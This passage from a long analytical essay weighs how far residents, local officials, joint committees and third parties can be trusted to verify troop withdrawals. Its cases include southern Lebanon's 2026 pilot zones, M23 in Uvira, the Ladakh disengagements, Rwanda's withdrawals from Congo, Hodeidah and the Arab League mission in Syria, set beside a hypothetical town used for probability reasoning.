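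Reporting gaps of this kind also occur outside Afghanistan's phone network. In *Systematic Measurement Error in Election Violence Data*, von Borzyskowski and Wahman (2019) compared conventional event data with surveys of domestic election monitors and found that the event data under-reported election violence, particularly in sparsely populated areas. ACLED acknowledges that media access has long been poor in Afghanistan's most remote regions and in those that insurgents controlled. Specialists still argue about how to compare the datasets. Öberg (2025) called one comparison of ACLED with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's dataset misleading and said that it rested on factual errors about the rival data.

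### Who is willing to inform, and on whom

Some reports are missing because nobody saw anything, and others because witnesses kept quiet. In *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, Lyall, Shiraito and Imai (2015) studied the second problem by surveying 2,700 men in 100 Afghan villages in late 2011. They asked about Guardians of Peace, a real programme that encouraged villagers to report insurgents through a telephone hotline or at a nearby base.

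Asking a villager directly whether he trusts foreign troops could put him in danger or lead him to lie out of politeness. The researchers instead described the programme to each man as endorsed by a spokesman for the international force, a Pashtun police official or a Tajik police official, chosen at random. They then asked whether he would call the hotline, whether he thought callers would stay anonymous and whether he would stop by a police post. They also asked separately about Taliban retaliation. Because only the endorser varied, differences in the average answers showed how much the choice of endorser affected the men's responses.

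Tajiks were much more willing to support the programme when a Tajik endorsed it, but a Pashtun's endorsement hardly changed their support. Among Tajiks whom combatants had harmed, the estimated probability of informing was about 20% with the Tajik endorser and 5% with the Pashtun one. Pashtuns also preferred an endorser from their own group, but only modestly. With the foreign spokesman, the typical Pashtun said he would not take part at all, and the typical Tajik said he was unlikely to.

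So an outsider who telephones Tolvar and hears nothing may have learned more about how the town sees her than about the garrison. A caller from the residents' own community might get a different answer from the same people. But the study measured only what men said they would do, not whether they later informed or whether what they said was true. It could not include women, and most of its districts were ethnically mixed, where this sort of preference may matter more.

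It also tested an argument by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006). As Lyall and colleagues summarize it, people denounce insurgents mostly where government forces are firmly in control and can protect informers, and keep quiet where control is contested. If this holds for Tolvar, reports about the garrison should be rarest while people are unsure whether it has gone. But the survey found no significant difference in willingness to inform between villages under Taliban control, contested villages and the rest. This is weaker evidence against Kalyvas than it might seem, because saying that one would inform is much safer than informing.

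In *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025) used declassified military files on 97,006 hotline calls, in-person tips and reports from regular sources in Afghanistan. Soldiers received more tips after weeks in which insurgent attacks had hurt more civilians than usual, and more successful operations followed the extra tips. The researchers estimated that in a district of average size, about 12 additional tips on roadside bombs led to the discovery of one more bomb the following week.

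The other 11 out of 12 tips were not necessarily false. Soldiers may have arrived after a bomb went off, two callers may have reported the same bomb, or a patrol may have been about to find it anyway. The figure does show that the tips as a whole contained useful information. The researchers thought it unlikely that the Taliban had caused a serious problem by flooding the hotlines with false calls, because most tips came through personal contacts. This reason would not apply to an editor who gathers tips by publishing a telephone number.

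Some informers have private reasons. The motives that Wright and colleagues quote from research on informers in Northern Ireland include spite, desperation and personal gain. A report made out of spite may still be true, since someone with a grudge against a policeman has good reason to notice that he used to be a soldier. But the person making it has a stake in the matter, and the listener may not know what the quarrel is. The editor can't assume that residents are neutral just because they belong to neither army.

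The number of tips depends on how people have been treated as well as on what there is to report. If the garrison stays in the quarry but stops harassing residents, they may be less inclined to complain, and calls to the editor could fall much as they would after a real withdrawal.

### What happens to a message in retelling

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass messages about risks from one to the next. The messages gradually lost their content, while people's sense of the danger spread and grew. In the study's computer simulations, small biases in judgment tended to become more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

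This suggests that frightening news may change differently in retelling from the news in the earlier example, which could only become more reassuring. By the fourth telling, a story about six soldiers at the north gate on Tuesday evening may have become a general warning that the army is still around. The fear is genuine, but the warning no longer includes the details needed to check it. An editor who hears such a warning should ask when and where the soldiers were seen and how many there were. If the speaker doesn't know, she should try to find the person who told him.

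The experiment's results can't replace the invented 10% error rate in the relay calculation for Tolvar, because the experiment measured lost content and the error rate is for reversed content. The experiment also used laypeople discussing risks, so it doesn't show how a story changes when someone in the chain, such as the mayor, wants the next person to believe something in particular.

### Using these results for a withdrawal

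None of these studies measures how accurately people report a withdrawal. The Congo project comes closest, but its reporters had no code for troops leaving. They sent 685 reports that troops were present, with separate codes for United Nations peacekeepers, government soldiers and other armed groups. Anyone using the data would have to infer a departure from when the reports stopped, and reports stop for other reasons too. After the project ended its weekly payments in January 2011, the messages declined gradually to zero by July, which would look much like peace on a chart.

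The Congo results give the editor a rough figure for her earlier calculation about silence and complaints. Suppose she has three trained reporters in Tolvar, with a 38% chance that none of them would report soldiers who were still there, as in the rough calculation for Congo. Suppose also that the chance of a false report when the soldiers have gone is 2%, an invented figure consistent with how few false reports the coordinator found. If none of the three reports any soldiers, the likelihood ratio in favour of withdrawal is 0.98/0.38, or about 2.6, which raises her probability of withdrawal from 0.5 to 0.72. A report of soldiers gives a ratio of 31 to 1 against withdrawal and lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.03. Further weeks of silence would add less than the first, because whatever kept the reporters quiet probably still applies.

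The low rate of false reports also comes from people describing attacks on their own villages. "They have gone" is a different kind of report, and in Tolvar the army wants residents to make it. The Congo results don't measure how often frightened people would do so falsely. They do give some reason to worry about relabelling, because the villagers attributed 14% of attacks to an unknown group, which suggests that residents can't always tell whose men they are seeing.

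Regular reporting can avoid part of the problem with silence. Reporters in the Congo project had to send at least one message a week to stay in it, but the message could be blank. A blank message showed that the reporter was still taking part, though not that he had looked for soldiers. The editor could ask the baker to walk past the barracks every Tuesday and Friday and tell her what he saw, even if he saw nothing. She would then have a first-hand report that one place was empty at a known time, and if he stopped calling, she would know that something had changed.

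## Withdrawals checked through residents and local officials

The studies of local reporting don't cover withdrawals, so evidence on how well residents and mayors report them must come from individual cases. In southern Lebanon, the Congolese city of Uvira and the Himalayan region of Ladakh, officials announced a pull-back, and people living nearby disputed or added to the official account.

### Southern Lebanon, 2026

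Israel invaded southern Lebanon in March 2026 after Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed armed movement and political party, fired rockets into Israel. On 26 June, Israel and Lebanon signed an American-brokered framework under which Israeli troops would leave in stages while the Lebanese army disarmed Hezbollah. The process would start in a few villages called "pilot zones".

Before any withdrawal, accounts differed on whether Israeli troops were even in one of the towns they were expected to leave. On 27 June the Israeli state broadcaster, citing unnamed sources, named Zawtar al-Gharbiya (West Zawtar) and Froun as the first places Israeli troops would leave, according to Shafaq News' *Israel maps first pullout amid deadly strikes in Southern Lebanon* (2026). Froun's mayor, Hassan Bazzi, denied that any Israeli troops were in his town. In L'Orient Today's *Froun mayor says town lies outside Israeli-designated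 ‘pilot zones,’ denies occupation claims* (2026), he said the town lay outside the "Yellow Line", which marks the strip of Lebanon that Israel holds, and that residents had seen only Lebanese soldiers there. The newspaper's correspondent and its own map of military operations supported his account.

On 20 July the US State Department announced that "pilot zone operations" had begun in Froun, Srifa and West Zawtar, according to Naharnet's *US says pilot zone operations in south Lebanon have begun*. The department did not claim that Israeli troops had been in all three. A few days earlier, Nasrallah had reported in *South Lebanon’s pilot zones* that the plan had two kinds of zone. In one, the Lebanese army would stay in villages it already held and clear them of weapons, and in the other Israeli troops would withdraw.

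The distinction soon got lost. The headline on a report by Prentis (2026), *US says Israeli withdrawal from south Lebanon 'pilot zones' has begun*, called the "operations" a withdrawal, though the summary below it cited Lebanese officials as saying that two of the villages had had no Israeli troops. FDD's *‘Pilot Zones’ Pitting Beirut Government Against Hezbollah Launched in South Lebanon* (2026), from a Washington think tank hostile to Hezbollah, opened with Israel ceding security control over three towns, but a few lines later placed two of them outside Israel's zone. Someone who read only the openings would have counted three withdrawals.

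*Pilot zone operations begin in three Lebanese villages* (Kirshner, 2026), an article for the Israeli channel i24NEWS, reports that Israel's army said it would redeploy in only one of the pilot areas. An Israeli source and another person told Haaretz that no Israeli soldier was in the other two villages, although they were under drone surveillance. That statement reached English readers third-hand, through L'Orient Today's *‘Pilot zones’* (2026), but it is still better evidence than the mayor's, because Israel would have gained credit from three withdrawals and its side had no obvious reason to admit to only one.

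The mayors' accounts, as reported abroad, don't fully agree. Ditz (2026), in *US Claims Lebanon Pilot Zones Launched, Locals Say Israeli Troops Haven’t Left*, reported on 20 July that Froun's mayor had seen no change and that Israeli troops were still on the outskirts. In June, Bazzi had said the Lebanese army was on the outskirts. Israeli troops may have come closer since then, or someone may have confused the two armies, or confused Froun with West Zawtar, whose mayor told L'Orient Today, also on 20 July, that Israeli soldiers were on the edge of his village. An editor could probably settle this by calling Bazzi and asking which army he meant, on which road and on which day.

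The accounts from Srifa are more consistent. Hussein Kamaleddine, an administrative head in the village, told Schaer and Hawila (*Lebanon's pilot zone plan*, 2026) that Israeli soldiers had never been stationed there. A municipal official said the same in Shafaq News' *A weapons-free Srifa*, and added that Lebanese soldiers had been in the village before it became a pilot zone. The two officials may well have talked to each other, but either could have known firsthand whether Israeli soldiers were stationed in the village.

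The evidence from West Zawtar is less clear. On 20 July its mayor, Abed Ezzeddine, said that Israeli soldiers kept positions on the outskirts and sometimes came in, looted, burned or blew up homes, and left. Nine days later Schaer and Hawila quoted him as saying Israeli soldiers had definitely been there. An Associated Press team reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Lebanese couple is among those returning to shattered homes* (2026) that it was unclear whether troops had been on the ground in the village. ACLED's *Can Lebanon's pilot security plan hold?* (2026) put only the eastern part of the village inside the Yellow Line.

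These accounts could all be true if the army had based itself next to the village and raided it. In that case, the withdrawal meant that the raids would stop and Lebanese troops could enter, a smaller change than most people would picture on hearing that an army had left a village. None of the accounts gives a number of soldiers or vehicles, so nobody could use them to check whether all the soldiers had left.

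Residents couldn't watch the departure either. Fighting had kept them out of West Zawtar, and the Lebanese army told them to stay away. On 21 July a senior Lebanese security official said that Israeli forces had withdrawn, and Lebanese troops went in, according to The Straits Times' *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says*. The Israeli military had confirmed its redeployment on 20 July but had no immediate comment on 21 July. On 22 July, The National found residents waiting for hours outside the village behind a line of Lebanese soldiers. The first residents entered on 24 July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Residents Enter Shattered South Lebanon Town After Israeli Withdrawal* (2026).

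The news of the departure therefore came from two interested parties, but the two armies were watching each other closely. Ya Libnan's *Lebanese army enters southern town after Israeli withdrawal* (2026) reports that the Lebanese army accused Israeli forces of firing near its units during the deployment. The Israelis answered that they had fired into the air after Lebanese personnel crossed about 150 metres into the Israeli zone near Zawtar al-Sharqiya (East Zawtar), the adjoining village. Since the armies argued publicly over this incident, they would probably also have argued over the withdrawal if Israeli troops had still been in the village they were said to have left. A week later the Associated Press team saw Lebanese trucks with mounted machine guns in West Zawtar's main square, and an armoured carrier blocking the road to East Zawtar about 100 yards away.

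Even careful journalists can change a report slightly when they pass it on. Schaer and Hawila wrote that the Associated Press journalists had seen Israeli drones over West Zawtar. In the version The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, the journalists reported explosions and smoke, and the mayor reported the drones. The drones were probably real, but a reader of Schaer and Hawila's article would think outsiders had confirmed them.

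Kayhan, an Iranian newspaper close to the state, used the villagers' testimony for its own ends. Its article *Returning Lebanese Find Israeli ‘Withdrawal’ Claim Totally Deceptive* repeated what residents and two Lebanese security sources had told Al Jazeera, that Israel had not occupied Froun or Srifa. This was accurate and matched the Israeli army's own account. Kayhan then credited Hezbollah's "fierce resistance" with keeping Israeli troops out of Froun and described the agreement as a humiliation for Lebanon. It also used testimony about two villages to judge the whole withdrawal, although its own article mentions that Israeli forces were in the third village. The residents' statements were still true, but Al Jazeera was a better source for them.

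### Life beside the withdrawal line

Once residents had returned to West Zawtar, they could report daily on what happened there. In October, Mariam Al-Yaghi, 67, stood on her upper balcony and showed Reuters journalists, whose report Arab News carried, military vehicles moving through East Zawtar, a few hundred metres away. She said that Israeli soldiers patrolled so close at night that she could hear their voices, and that a small drone often followed her around her garden. The journalists saw a drone themselves while they were talking to the mayor. It came down to within a few metres of them, hovered for a few minutes and flew off towards East Zawtar. The Israeli military said that it used drones to identify threats.

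Yaghi's account is good evidence that Israeli troops were still very near the village, but not of how many there were. The voices at night could have come from troops on their own side of the line or from a patrol that had crossed it, and she may not have been able to tell which in the dark. Residents could also report which land they could use. This may be the most useful thing they knew, because an army can leave a village and still control access to its farmland. People with olive groves near Israeli positions told Reuters that they had to request access through a US-led coordination mechanism between the two armies.

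The agreement also required the removal of Hezbollah's weapons and fighters, but residents are much less reliable witnesses to this. Hezbollah's members may be their neighbours or relatives, and weapons kept indoors can't be seen from the street. On 5 November Ynet's *Hezbollah is back* cited footage and reports collected by the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, showing that a health organization and a charity affiliated with Hezbollah were active in West Zawtar again. Israeli officials saw this as a sign that Hezbollah was returning. The health organization had published some of the footage itself, so it wasn't hiding its presence, but footage of people recovering bodies doesn't show that Hezbollah's fighters or weapons had come back.

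The framework called for the "verified disarmament" of armed groups (quoted by the Middle East Institute), to be checked by a third party. By November the two sides had still not agreed on one. *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*, published by Eurasia Review, cites a Washington Institute assessment of 15 November, which found that none of the first pilot zones had been formally certified. Sada El-Balad (2026) reported that the United Nations force in the south had begun handing over positions and that its mandate was due to end on 31 December.

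Nobody in West Zawtar could have said whether Israel meant to leave the rest of the south, but Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, had publicly ruled out any withdrawal from Lebanon until Hezbollah disarmed (Shafaq News, *Israel ties withdrawal to Hezbollah, Hamas disarmament*, 2026). On 24 November, Lebanon24 (2026) quoted a senior Israeli security official calling the pilot project a farce. It also reported that Israel and Lebanon were working on a new one, in an area of about 160 villages between the Yellow Line and the Litani river. These villages all lie outside the land the Israeli army holds, so the question Froun's mayor raised in June will come up again if the project goes ahead.

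### Uvira, December 2025 to January 2026

M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda, captured the city of Uvira in eastern Congo on 10 December 2025. A week later, after sharp criticism from the United States, the group said it had begun to pull out.

A civil society representative, who asked for anonymity, told the news agency AFP that there had been many M23 men at city hall, at the police and in front of the banks, and that people woke the next morning to find police officers there instead. The witness in effect supplied a small baseline by knowing who had stood at each place before the announcement. The AFP report, which Modern Ghana carried, also cites local and security sources who identified the police as M23's and said that its intelligence agents were still in the city in plain clothes.

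An M23 official then confirmed to AFP that "police and soldiers in plain clothes" were still in Uvira, along with the group's intelligence services. This is the relabelling the editor worried about in Tolvar. Residents could see the uniforms had changed, but they would have had trouble proving who the men in ordinary clothes were. The official had no obvious reason to make this up, although the admission may not have been painful. M23 had asked mediators to ensure Uvira was protected from violence and reprisals, so he may have regarded the police as a service to the city.

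Local and security sources had also seen troops move towards the north of the city, but they couldn't follow them. The provincial authorities said M23's forces were nine kilometres away with their artillery and had "no intention whatsoever of returning". M23 would not tell AFP how far its troops had gone or where they were. Nine kilometres is within the range of most artillery, so even if the figure was right, the guns could probably still reach Uvira.

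Congo's government spokesman, Patrick Muyaya, said that the withdrawal would be valid only if government services could verify it "by regaining control of the city". This was a stricter test than a finding by one of the joint bodies that monitor ceasefires in eastern Congo. The government got the check it had demanded in January 2026, when M23's remaining forces left and Congolese forces moved back in. The returning forces would almost certainly have noticed if M23 troops still held places such as the city hall. Their return is much weaker evidence that M23's intelligence staff left, because those staff had been in plain clothes since at least December and could have stayed on as private citizens.

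### Ladakh, 2021 to 2024

India and China have never agreed on their border in Ladakh. After a clash in June 2020 killed soldiers on both sides, each army moved large forces up to the line that separates them. In February 2021 the two governments announced a disengagement, or mutual pullback of troops, on both banks of Pangong Lake. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that Chinese troops would move east of a mountain spur called Finger 8, Indian troops would stay near Finger 3, and neither army would patrol the ground in between for the time being.

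Commercial satellite images from that month showed that Chinese tents and vehicles were gone from places where they had stood in late January. Outsiders could therefore confirm the visible part of this withdrawal without local witnesses. But the herders who graze goats and yaks near the line knew where they could no longer take their animals, which the images couldn't show.

This became a public dispute in September 2022, when the armies disengaged near Gogra and Hot Springs. India's foreign ministry said that both sides would dismantle their temporary structures and verify this mutually. Konchok Stanzin, who represented the border area of Chushul on the local hill council, complained that Indian troops had also given up undisputed ground and that his constituents' pastures had become part of a buffer zone. The ministry and the councillor could both be right, because a buffer zone without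 Chinese soldiers counts as a successful disengagement but is lost land to a herder who can't enter it. Satellite images of an empty valley don't show whether herders are allowed to graze there.

Stanzin was a politician whose voters wanted their pastures back, so he had a reason to describe the loss in strong terms. But his claim about access was easy to test, since anyone could ask several herders where they had grazed before 2020 and whether soldiers now turned them back. His claim that India had given up undisputed ground was harder to check because it depended on old patrol records held by the army.

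In January 2024, herders filmed themselves arguing with Chinese soldiers who were trying to stop them grazing near Kakjung, in eastern Ladakh, and Stanzin circulated the video. The video is strong evidence that Chinese soldiers were at one place on one day, but it can't show whether they had crossed the line, since the two governments disagree about where it runs.

An October 2024 agreement covered patrols at Depsang and Demchok, the last two places where the armies still blocked each other, but left the earlier buffer zones in place. Satellite images again showed structures coming down. Herders could tell each season whether they could use a pasture, but they could not count the tens of thousands of troops that the two armies kept farther back or know how long the arrangement would last.

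### Partisan witnesses with a view of the street

Many of these witnesses had taken a side. Froun's authorities sent Schaer and Hawila a written statement rejecting the pilot zone plan as "serving the enemy", and The National's reporters found the road through Froun lined with posters of recently killed Hezbollah fighters. A mayor there had reasons to deny that his town was a pilot zone even if it was one, because the label could bring weapons searches and a confrontation with Hezbollah. His denial alone deserves only modest weight.

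It helps to separate what partisan witnesses observe from what they conclude. Residents of Srifa who spoke to Shafaq News were divided about the Lebanese army. Hassan, 18, said he would let soldiers search his home, and his friend Jawad said he never would. But the residents interviewed said soldiers had not searched any private homes. This supports a complaint by Israeli officials, reported by Ynet, that the Lebanese army avoids entering homes. I trust that observation more than the same residents' opinions about whom the army was really protecting, because people on both sides of the argument accepted it and some had no wish to help Israel.

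Journalists also hear only from the people they can reach. A week after the handover, about 15 families had returned to West Zawtar. One woman told the Associated Press that she and her husband would sleep there to show the Israelis that they would not leave. People willing to live in a ruined village next to a foreign army are probably more committed than those who stayed in Beirut. Journalists who interview only the first to return may therefore get a one-sided sample, even if everyone they interview is truthful.

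The usual argument for relying on local witnesses is that they see a place every day, while inspectors and reporters only visit. This applies well to Uvira, where people could compare Thursday morning with the day before. It doesn't apply to West Zawtar during the weeks that mattered most, because until 24 July the people with a continuous view were soldiers and drone operators. In Ladakh it applies only to the pastures that herders use, in the seasons when they use them.

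Even witnesses with a continuous view can go beyond what they see. In October, people from East Zawtar, whom the Israeli army had kept from their homes, sat in West Zawtar's main square and looked across the valley at their village. One man told Reuters that he had seen lights on in his house over the previous three weeks and that he expected soldiers were laying explosives there. A reporter could have checked the lights by watching from the square one evening. The explosives were a guess, though a reasonable one, given how many of his neighbours' houses the army had already destroyed.

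## Withdrawals checked by joint committees and third parties

The residents of West Zawtar could not watch the Israeli army leave, and the people of Uvira saw M23's troops go north but not where they stopped. Parties to a conflict often try to fill such gaps by setting up a body to check withdrawals. This body is a joint committee if its members include the parties being checked. The parties may instead leave the work to outsiders both have accepted, usually called a third party.

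### Members, access and the right to publish

Suppose the garrison's army and its rival set up a joint committee for Tolvar, with two officers from each side, chaired by a general from a neutral country. The rival's officers complain that there are howitzers in the quarry. The committee agrees to look, the garrison's army lets it through the roadblock, and the five members inspect the quarry and write a report. The garrison's army can interfere at every step. Its officers can object to the visit, its soldiers can hold the cars at the roadblock until the howitzers are gone, and its officers can refuse to sign the report.

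If a report needs everyone's signature, the committee will hardly ever announce that the garrison is still there, because the garrison's own officers would have to agree. An announcement that the garrison has gone would be strong evidence, because the rival's officers would have signed too. Suppose the committee would issue a joint confirmation with probability 0.6 if the garrison had gone and 0.05 if it hadn't. A confirmation would then raise the editor's probability that it has gone from 0.5 to 0.92. If the committee has had time to do its work and has published nothing, her probability should fall to about 0.3, because under this rule she should expect no finding if the army has stayed.

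Negotiators can weaken the veto by letting the chair report alone, or by having the parties promise in advance to accept whatever the outsiders find, as Rwanda and Congo did in 2002.

### Rwanda's withdrawal from Congo, 2002

Rwanda sent thousands of troops into Congo in 1998 to back rebels there. On 30 July 2002, in Pretoria, it agreed to withdraw them while Congo disarmed the Rwandan groups that had fled across the border after taking part in the 1994 genocide. The two governments gave the job of checking to a third party, which they defined as the UN Secretary-General and South Africa. PA-X's *Programme of Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2002) let the third party verify information by whatever measures it thought necessary and bound both governments to accept its reports as final.

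The resulting Third Party Verification Mechanism had a secretariat of two UN officials and four South Africans, with nobody from Rwanda or Congo, according to the United Nations (2002). South Africa had also brokered the agreement, so it had some reason to want a good result, like Kydd's mediator who cares only about peace.

The secretariat had little time. The agreement allowed 90 days for the whole programme, and the mechanism first met on 21 August. Rwanda gave it an initial withdrawal plan, which on a first reading left out much of what the mechanism needed. The troops began to leave on 17 September, less than four weeks after that first meeting.

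The last 1,152 Rwandan soldiers crossed from Goma into Rwanda on 5 October, according to UN News' *Rwandan Patriotic Army completes troops withdrawal from DR of Congo*. Senior staff of the UN mission in Congo watched them leave, as did the Third Party Verification Mechanism and an older joint committee that included all the recognized parties to the war. The UN mission said it had physically counted 20,941 of the 23,760 soldiers that Rwanda's military command had declared.

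This is very good evidence that about 21,000 Rwandan soldiers left Congo. It is weaker evidence that all of them did, because the original total came from the army being checked. The Rwandan command said that the missing 2,819, about 12% of the total, had been on leave, in training or on other assignments. Congo's defence minister said that Rwandan soldiers were hiding in civilian clothes and concealing their weapons, according to the Mail & Guardian's *3 000 Rwandan troops disappear* (2002). Each explanation suited the side that gave it, but leave lists and training records could have tested Rwanda's.

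The shortfall alone is weak evidence of cheating. A commander who planned to leave 2,819 men behind would probably have declared only 20,941, and a count at the border could not have revealed the omission.

Later that month Rwanda sent the Security Council a statement by the verification mechanism. According to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 25 October 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Rwanda* (2002), the statement reported that total withdrawal was complete on 5 October. That is a stronger claim than the border count could support.

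Africa Confidential's *Soldiers go, plunderers stay* (2002) reports the findings of a separate panel of UN experts that was investigating the plunder of Congo's resources. The panel found that a self-sustaining war economy had grown up in the areas where Rwandan, Ugandan and Zimbabwean troops had been, with profits going to networks of officers, politicians and business people. It also alleged that Rwandan units specializing in mining had stayed on without their uniforms. Observers at a border crossing can't detect this, because the men never come to the border. Rwanda told reporters at the United Nations that the withdrawal had been total, and accused those behind the panels of manipulating reports.

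### What happened to the complaints

Local people soon reported seeing Rwandan troops in areas the soldiers were supposed to have left, and Congo's government supported the reports. On 4 December the UN mission sent observers to Bukavu, near the Rwandan border, and said a second team would go to other places the following week, according to allAfrica's *Monuc to Verify Withdrawal* (2002). This was a sensible use of second-hand reports, because the mission could use them to choose where to look without first deciding whether they were true.

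The public record of what observers found is patchy. On 31 January 2003 the UN mission reported in a press release that Rwandan troops were moving in the east and north-east. Rwanda objected, and on 6 February the mission stated in a second release that observers had tried to verify those reports and had found no Rwandan troops in Ituri, in the north-east, or in the east. This account comes from the Rwandan Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2003), which had an interest in publicizing the second release. But both releases were public, so a misquotation would have been easy to expose.

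Observers could not have searched a region that size in the six days available, so they had probably checked the places named in the reports and found no Rwandans there. On another occasion, a Catholic bishop and a militia allied with Congo's government reported that truckloads of Rwandan and Burundian troops had re-entered the country. The mission said it was "not in a position to confirm the accusations", according to IRIN's *DRC-Rwanda*. The mission might have said this because its observers couldn't reach the road, so an editor can't assume it was a polite denial.

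The third party had authority over the findings but could not go everywhere in the country. In 2003 it reported to the Secretary-General and South Africa's president on several questions, including whether any Rwandan troops were still in Congo. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, said the verification teams had still not been able to get permission to visit some sites. Whoever controlled those sites could not veto the report, but could keep evidence out of it by refusing access.

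In October 2003 Amnesty International reported that Rwanda still had troops in Congo, and Rwanda dismissed this as "speculation and innuendo", according to Pambazuka News' *drc/rwanda* (2003). In June 2004 Rwanda asked for a third-party verification mechanism to help settle tensions with Congo, according to Pambazuka News' *DRC/Rwanda* (2004). A government that expects false accusations has good reason to want a credible checker, but a guilty government may also ask for a checker it thinks it can manage.

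In November 2004 Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, told parliament that Rwandan troops could already be in Congo to deal with Hutu extremists, according to the African Union (2022). His statement is weak evidence about whether the 2002 withdrawal was complete, but it shows that checks for a return have to continue long after a withdrawal. The Pretoria programme allowed 90 days, with a final report due within another 30.

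### Congo and Rwanda again, 2025–26

By 2025 Congo, the UN and several Western governments were accusing Rwanda of backing M23 with troops and weapons, which Rwanda denied. In the US-brokered Washington accords that followed, Rwanda promised to withdraw its forces and Congo promised to disband the FDLR, an armed group linked to the 1994 genocide. Qatar mediated separate talks between Congo and M23 in Doha. Each process has its own body to check compliance.

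The Washington body, the Joint Security Coordination Mechanism, is a joint committee on which Congo and Rwanda sit with the United States, Qatar, Togo and the African Union Commission. At its sixth meeting, in August 2026, Congo and Rwanda agreed to advance two initiatives to strengthen monitoring on the ground, and asked the United States to comment on them by the next meeting. The six participants' joint statement, published in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), describes Congo's plan for disarming the FDLR but does not mention Rwandan troops.

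Outside the committee, the United States accuses Rwanda of keeping troops in eastern Congo and has imposed sanctions on the Rwandan army, according to allAfrica (2026). Sanctions don't show outsiders the evidence behind them. But the United States brokered the deal and would have gained credit from a completed withdrawal, so its accusation deserves more weight than the same accusation from Congo.

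UN experts reached a similar conclusion. According to a French-language summary by allAfrica, they found that the withdrawals Rwanda and M23 had announced were mostly "tactical repositionings" of 15 to 20 kilometres, and that Rwandan reinforcements, including air-defence systems, kept arriving until April 2026. The move from Tolvar to the quarry was similar but shorter. The experts also found that Congo had not kept its promise to neutralize the FDLR. *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo* (Mcmakin, 2026) says that overall they found violations by all parties, which makes it harder to dismiss the experts as Congo's allies.

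In one respect, a Rwandan withdrawal is harder to verify now than it was in 2002. Rwanda then admitted having an army in Congo and declared its size. It now denies sending troops to help M23, so it is unlikely to provide a list of them. Without that list, even a perfect count at the border could not show what share had left.

The Doha body, the Expanded Joint Verification Mechanism Plus, can't fill this gap because the ceasefire it monitors doesn't cover the withdrawal of Rwandan forces, as Bram Verelst and Nicodemus Minde point out in an Institute for Security Studies analysis, allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*. Its team has three officers from Congo's army and three from M23, under a Zambian general with an Angolan deputy, according to KT Press' *Finally, Kinshasa Government Steps Foot in Goma After Nearly Two Years* (2026). It is expected to investigate suspected violations within 72 hours.

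The body took ten months to start operating. Mansaly, in *RDC*, dates the agreement to October 2025, the terms of reference to February, the operating memorandum to April, and the arrival of Congo's three officers in Goma to July. M23, which controls the city, expelled one of them within days.

Congo said that M23 had no valid reason and wanted to delay the mechanism. M23 sources told RFI's *Est de la RDC* that the man didn't match the identity in the official papers. They said he was a former military intelligence officer who had served in Goma, and they suspected he had come to spy. If he was an intelligence officer, both sides may have had a point, because knowing Goma and its armed groups would help him with either inspecting or spying.

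The first mission left for Minembwe, in the highlands of South Kivu, on 24 August 2026. UN helicopters carried government and M23 representatives and observers from other countries in the region, with further stops planned at Uvira and Kalehe, according to Africanews. In September, allAfrica reported that the Minembwe mission had taken place but gave no findings, and in October Africanews' *DRC* (2026) mentioned only that it had deployed. From these reports, an editor could write that the two sides had managed to carry out a visit together, but not that either had kept the ceasefire.

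A report on Uvira would have come late anyway, because M23's forces had left in January. Residents had been the main witnesses. In late August a team could have checked whether M23 soldiers were openly in the city, but not how many had left in January. Verelst and Minde say that M23's withdrawals from Uvira in January and the Ruzizi Plain in May "lacked neutral verification". The mechanism's second mission, to Masisi in North Kivu, could not take place, according to an assessment described in PressAfrik's *Est de la RDC*. New fighting broke out in Masisi in October.

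### Hodeidah, 2018–19

In December 2018 Yemen's internationally recognized government and the Houthis, the movement that controlled most of the north, agreed in Stockholm to pull their forces out of the city of Hodeidah and three nearby Red Sea ports. A committee with delegates from both sides and a UN chair would oversee the redeployment. Local security forces would then take over "in accordance with Yemeni law", but the two sides had not agreed on who those forces were.

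On 29 December the Houthis announced they had handed Hodeidah's port to the coast guard. The government said the coast guards were Houthi fighters in different uniforms. The committee's chair, the retired Dutch general Patrick Cammaert, would not accept the handover. The UN said a redeployment would be credible only if both parties and the UN could observe and verify it.

In May 2019 the Houthis again acted without the government, but this time they let the UN watch. Over four days, UN teams watched from all three ports at once as the fighters left and the coast guard took over. The UN confirmed this and said more work remained to clear military positions. Government officials said the Houthis had handed the ports to themselves.

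Both could be right. The UN teams could see armed men leave and others arrive, but they could not tell by looking whom the new men obeyed. To know that, they would have needed an agreed list of names, perhaps the coast guard's payroll from before the Houthis took the city in 2014. The government wanted the people from before 2014 back in their posts, and the Houthis did not accept this. The parties had not settled in Stockholm who should hold those posts, so the UN had no agreed basis for judging the new men.

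In May 2019, the headline "UN confirms Houthi withdrawal" would have been accurate, and most readers would have taken it to mean that the Houthis no longer controlled the ports. The government seems to have feared that interpretation. Later that month its president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, wrote to the Secretary-General accusing the UN envoy, Martin Griffiths, of favouring the Houthis.

The committee could still be useful without establishing who the coast guards were. When the delegates could not agree on a safe place to meet on land, the UN put them on a ship in the Red Sea, where they discussed how to separate their forces. The full-scale battle for the port that aid agencies had feared did not take place in 2019.

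### The Arab League in Syria, 2011–12

The Arab League's mission to Syria shows that excluding the parties from a monitoring body doesn't by itself make it independent. In December 2011 the Syrian government agreed to admit League monitors, who were to check, among other things, whether it was removing troops from areas where people were protesting. About 165 monitors from Arab states took part. Their leader was a Sudanese general, Mohammed al-Dabi, whom many Syrians distrusted because of his earlier posts under Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. Syrian officials provided security for the visits, so the authorities could know where the monitors were going, and residents had to consider whether officials were listening.

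In January 2012 Dabi reported that the army had withdrawn its tanks and heavy weapons from cities. Anwar Malek, an Algerian monitor who had resigned after working in Homs, said the army had only hidden its tanks and had brought them back when the monitors left. Dabi replied that Malek had hardly left his hotel.

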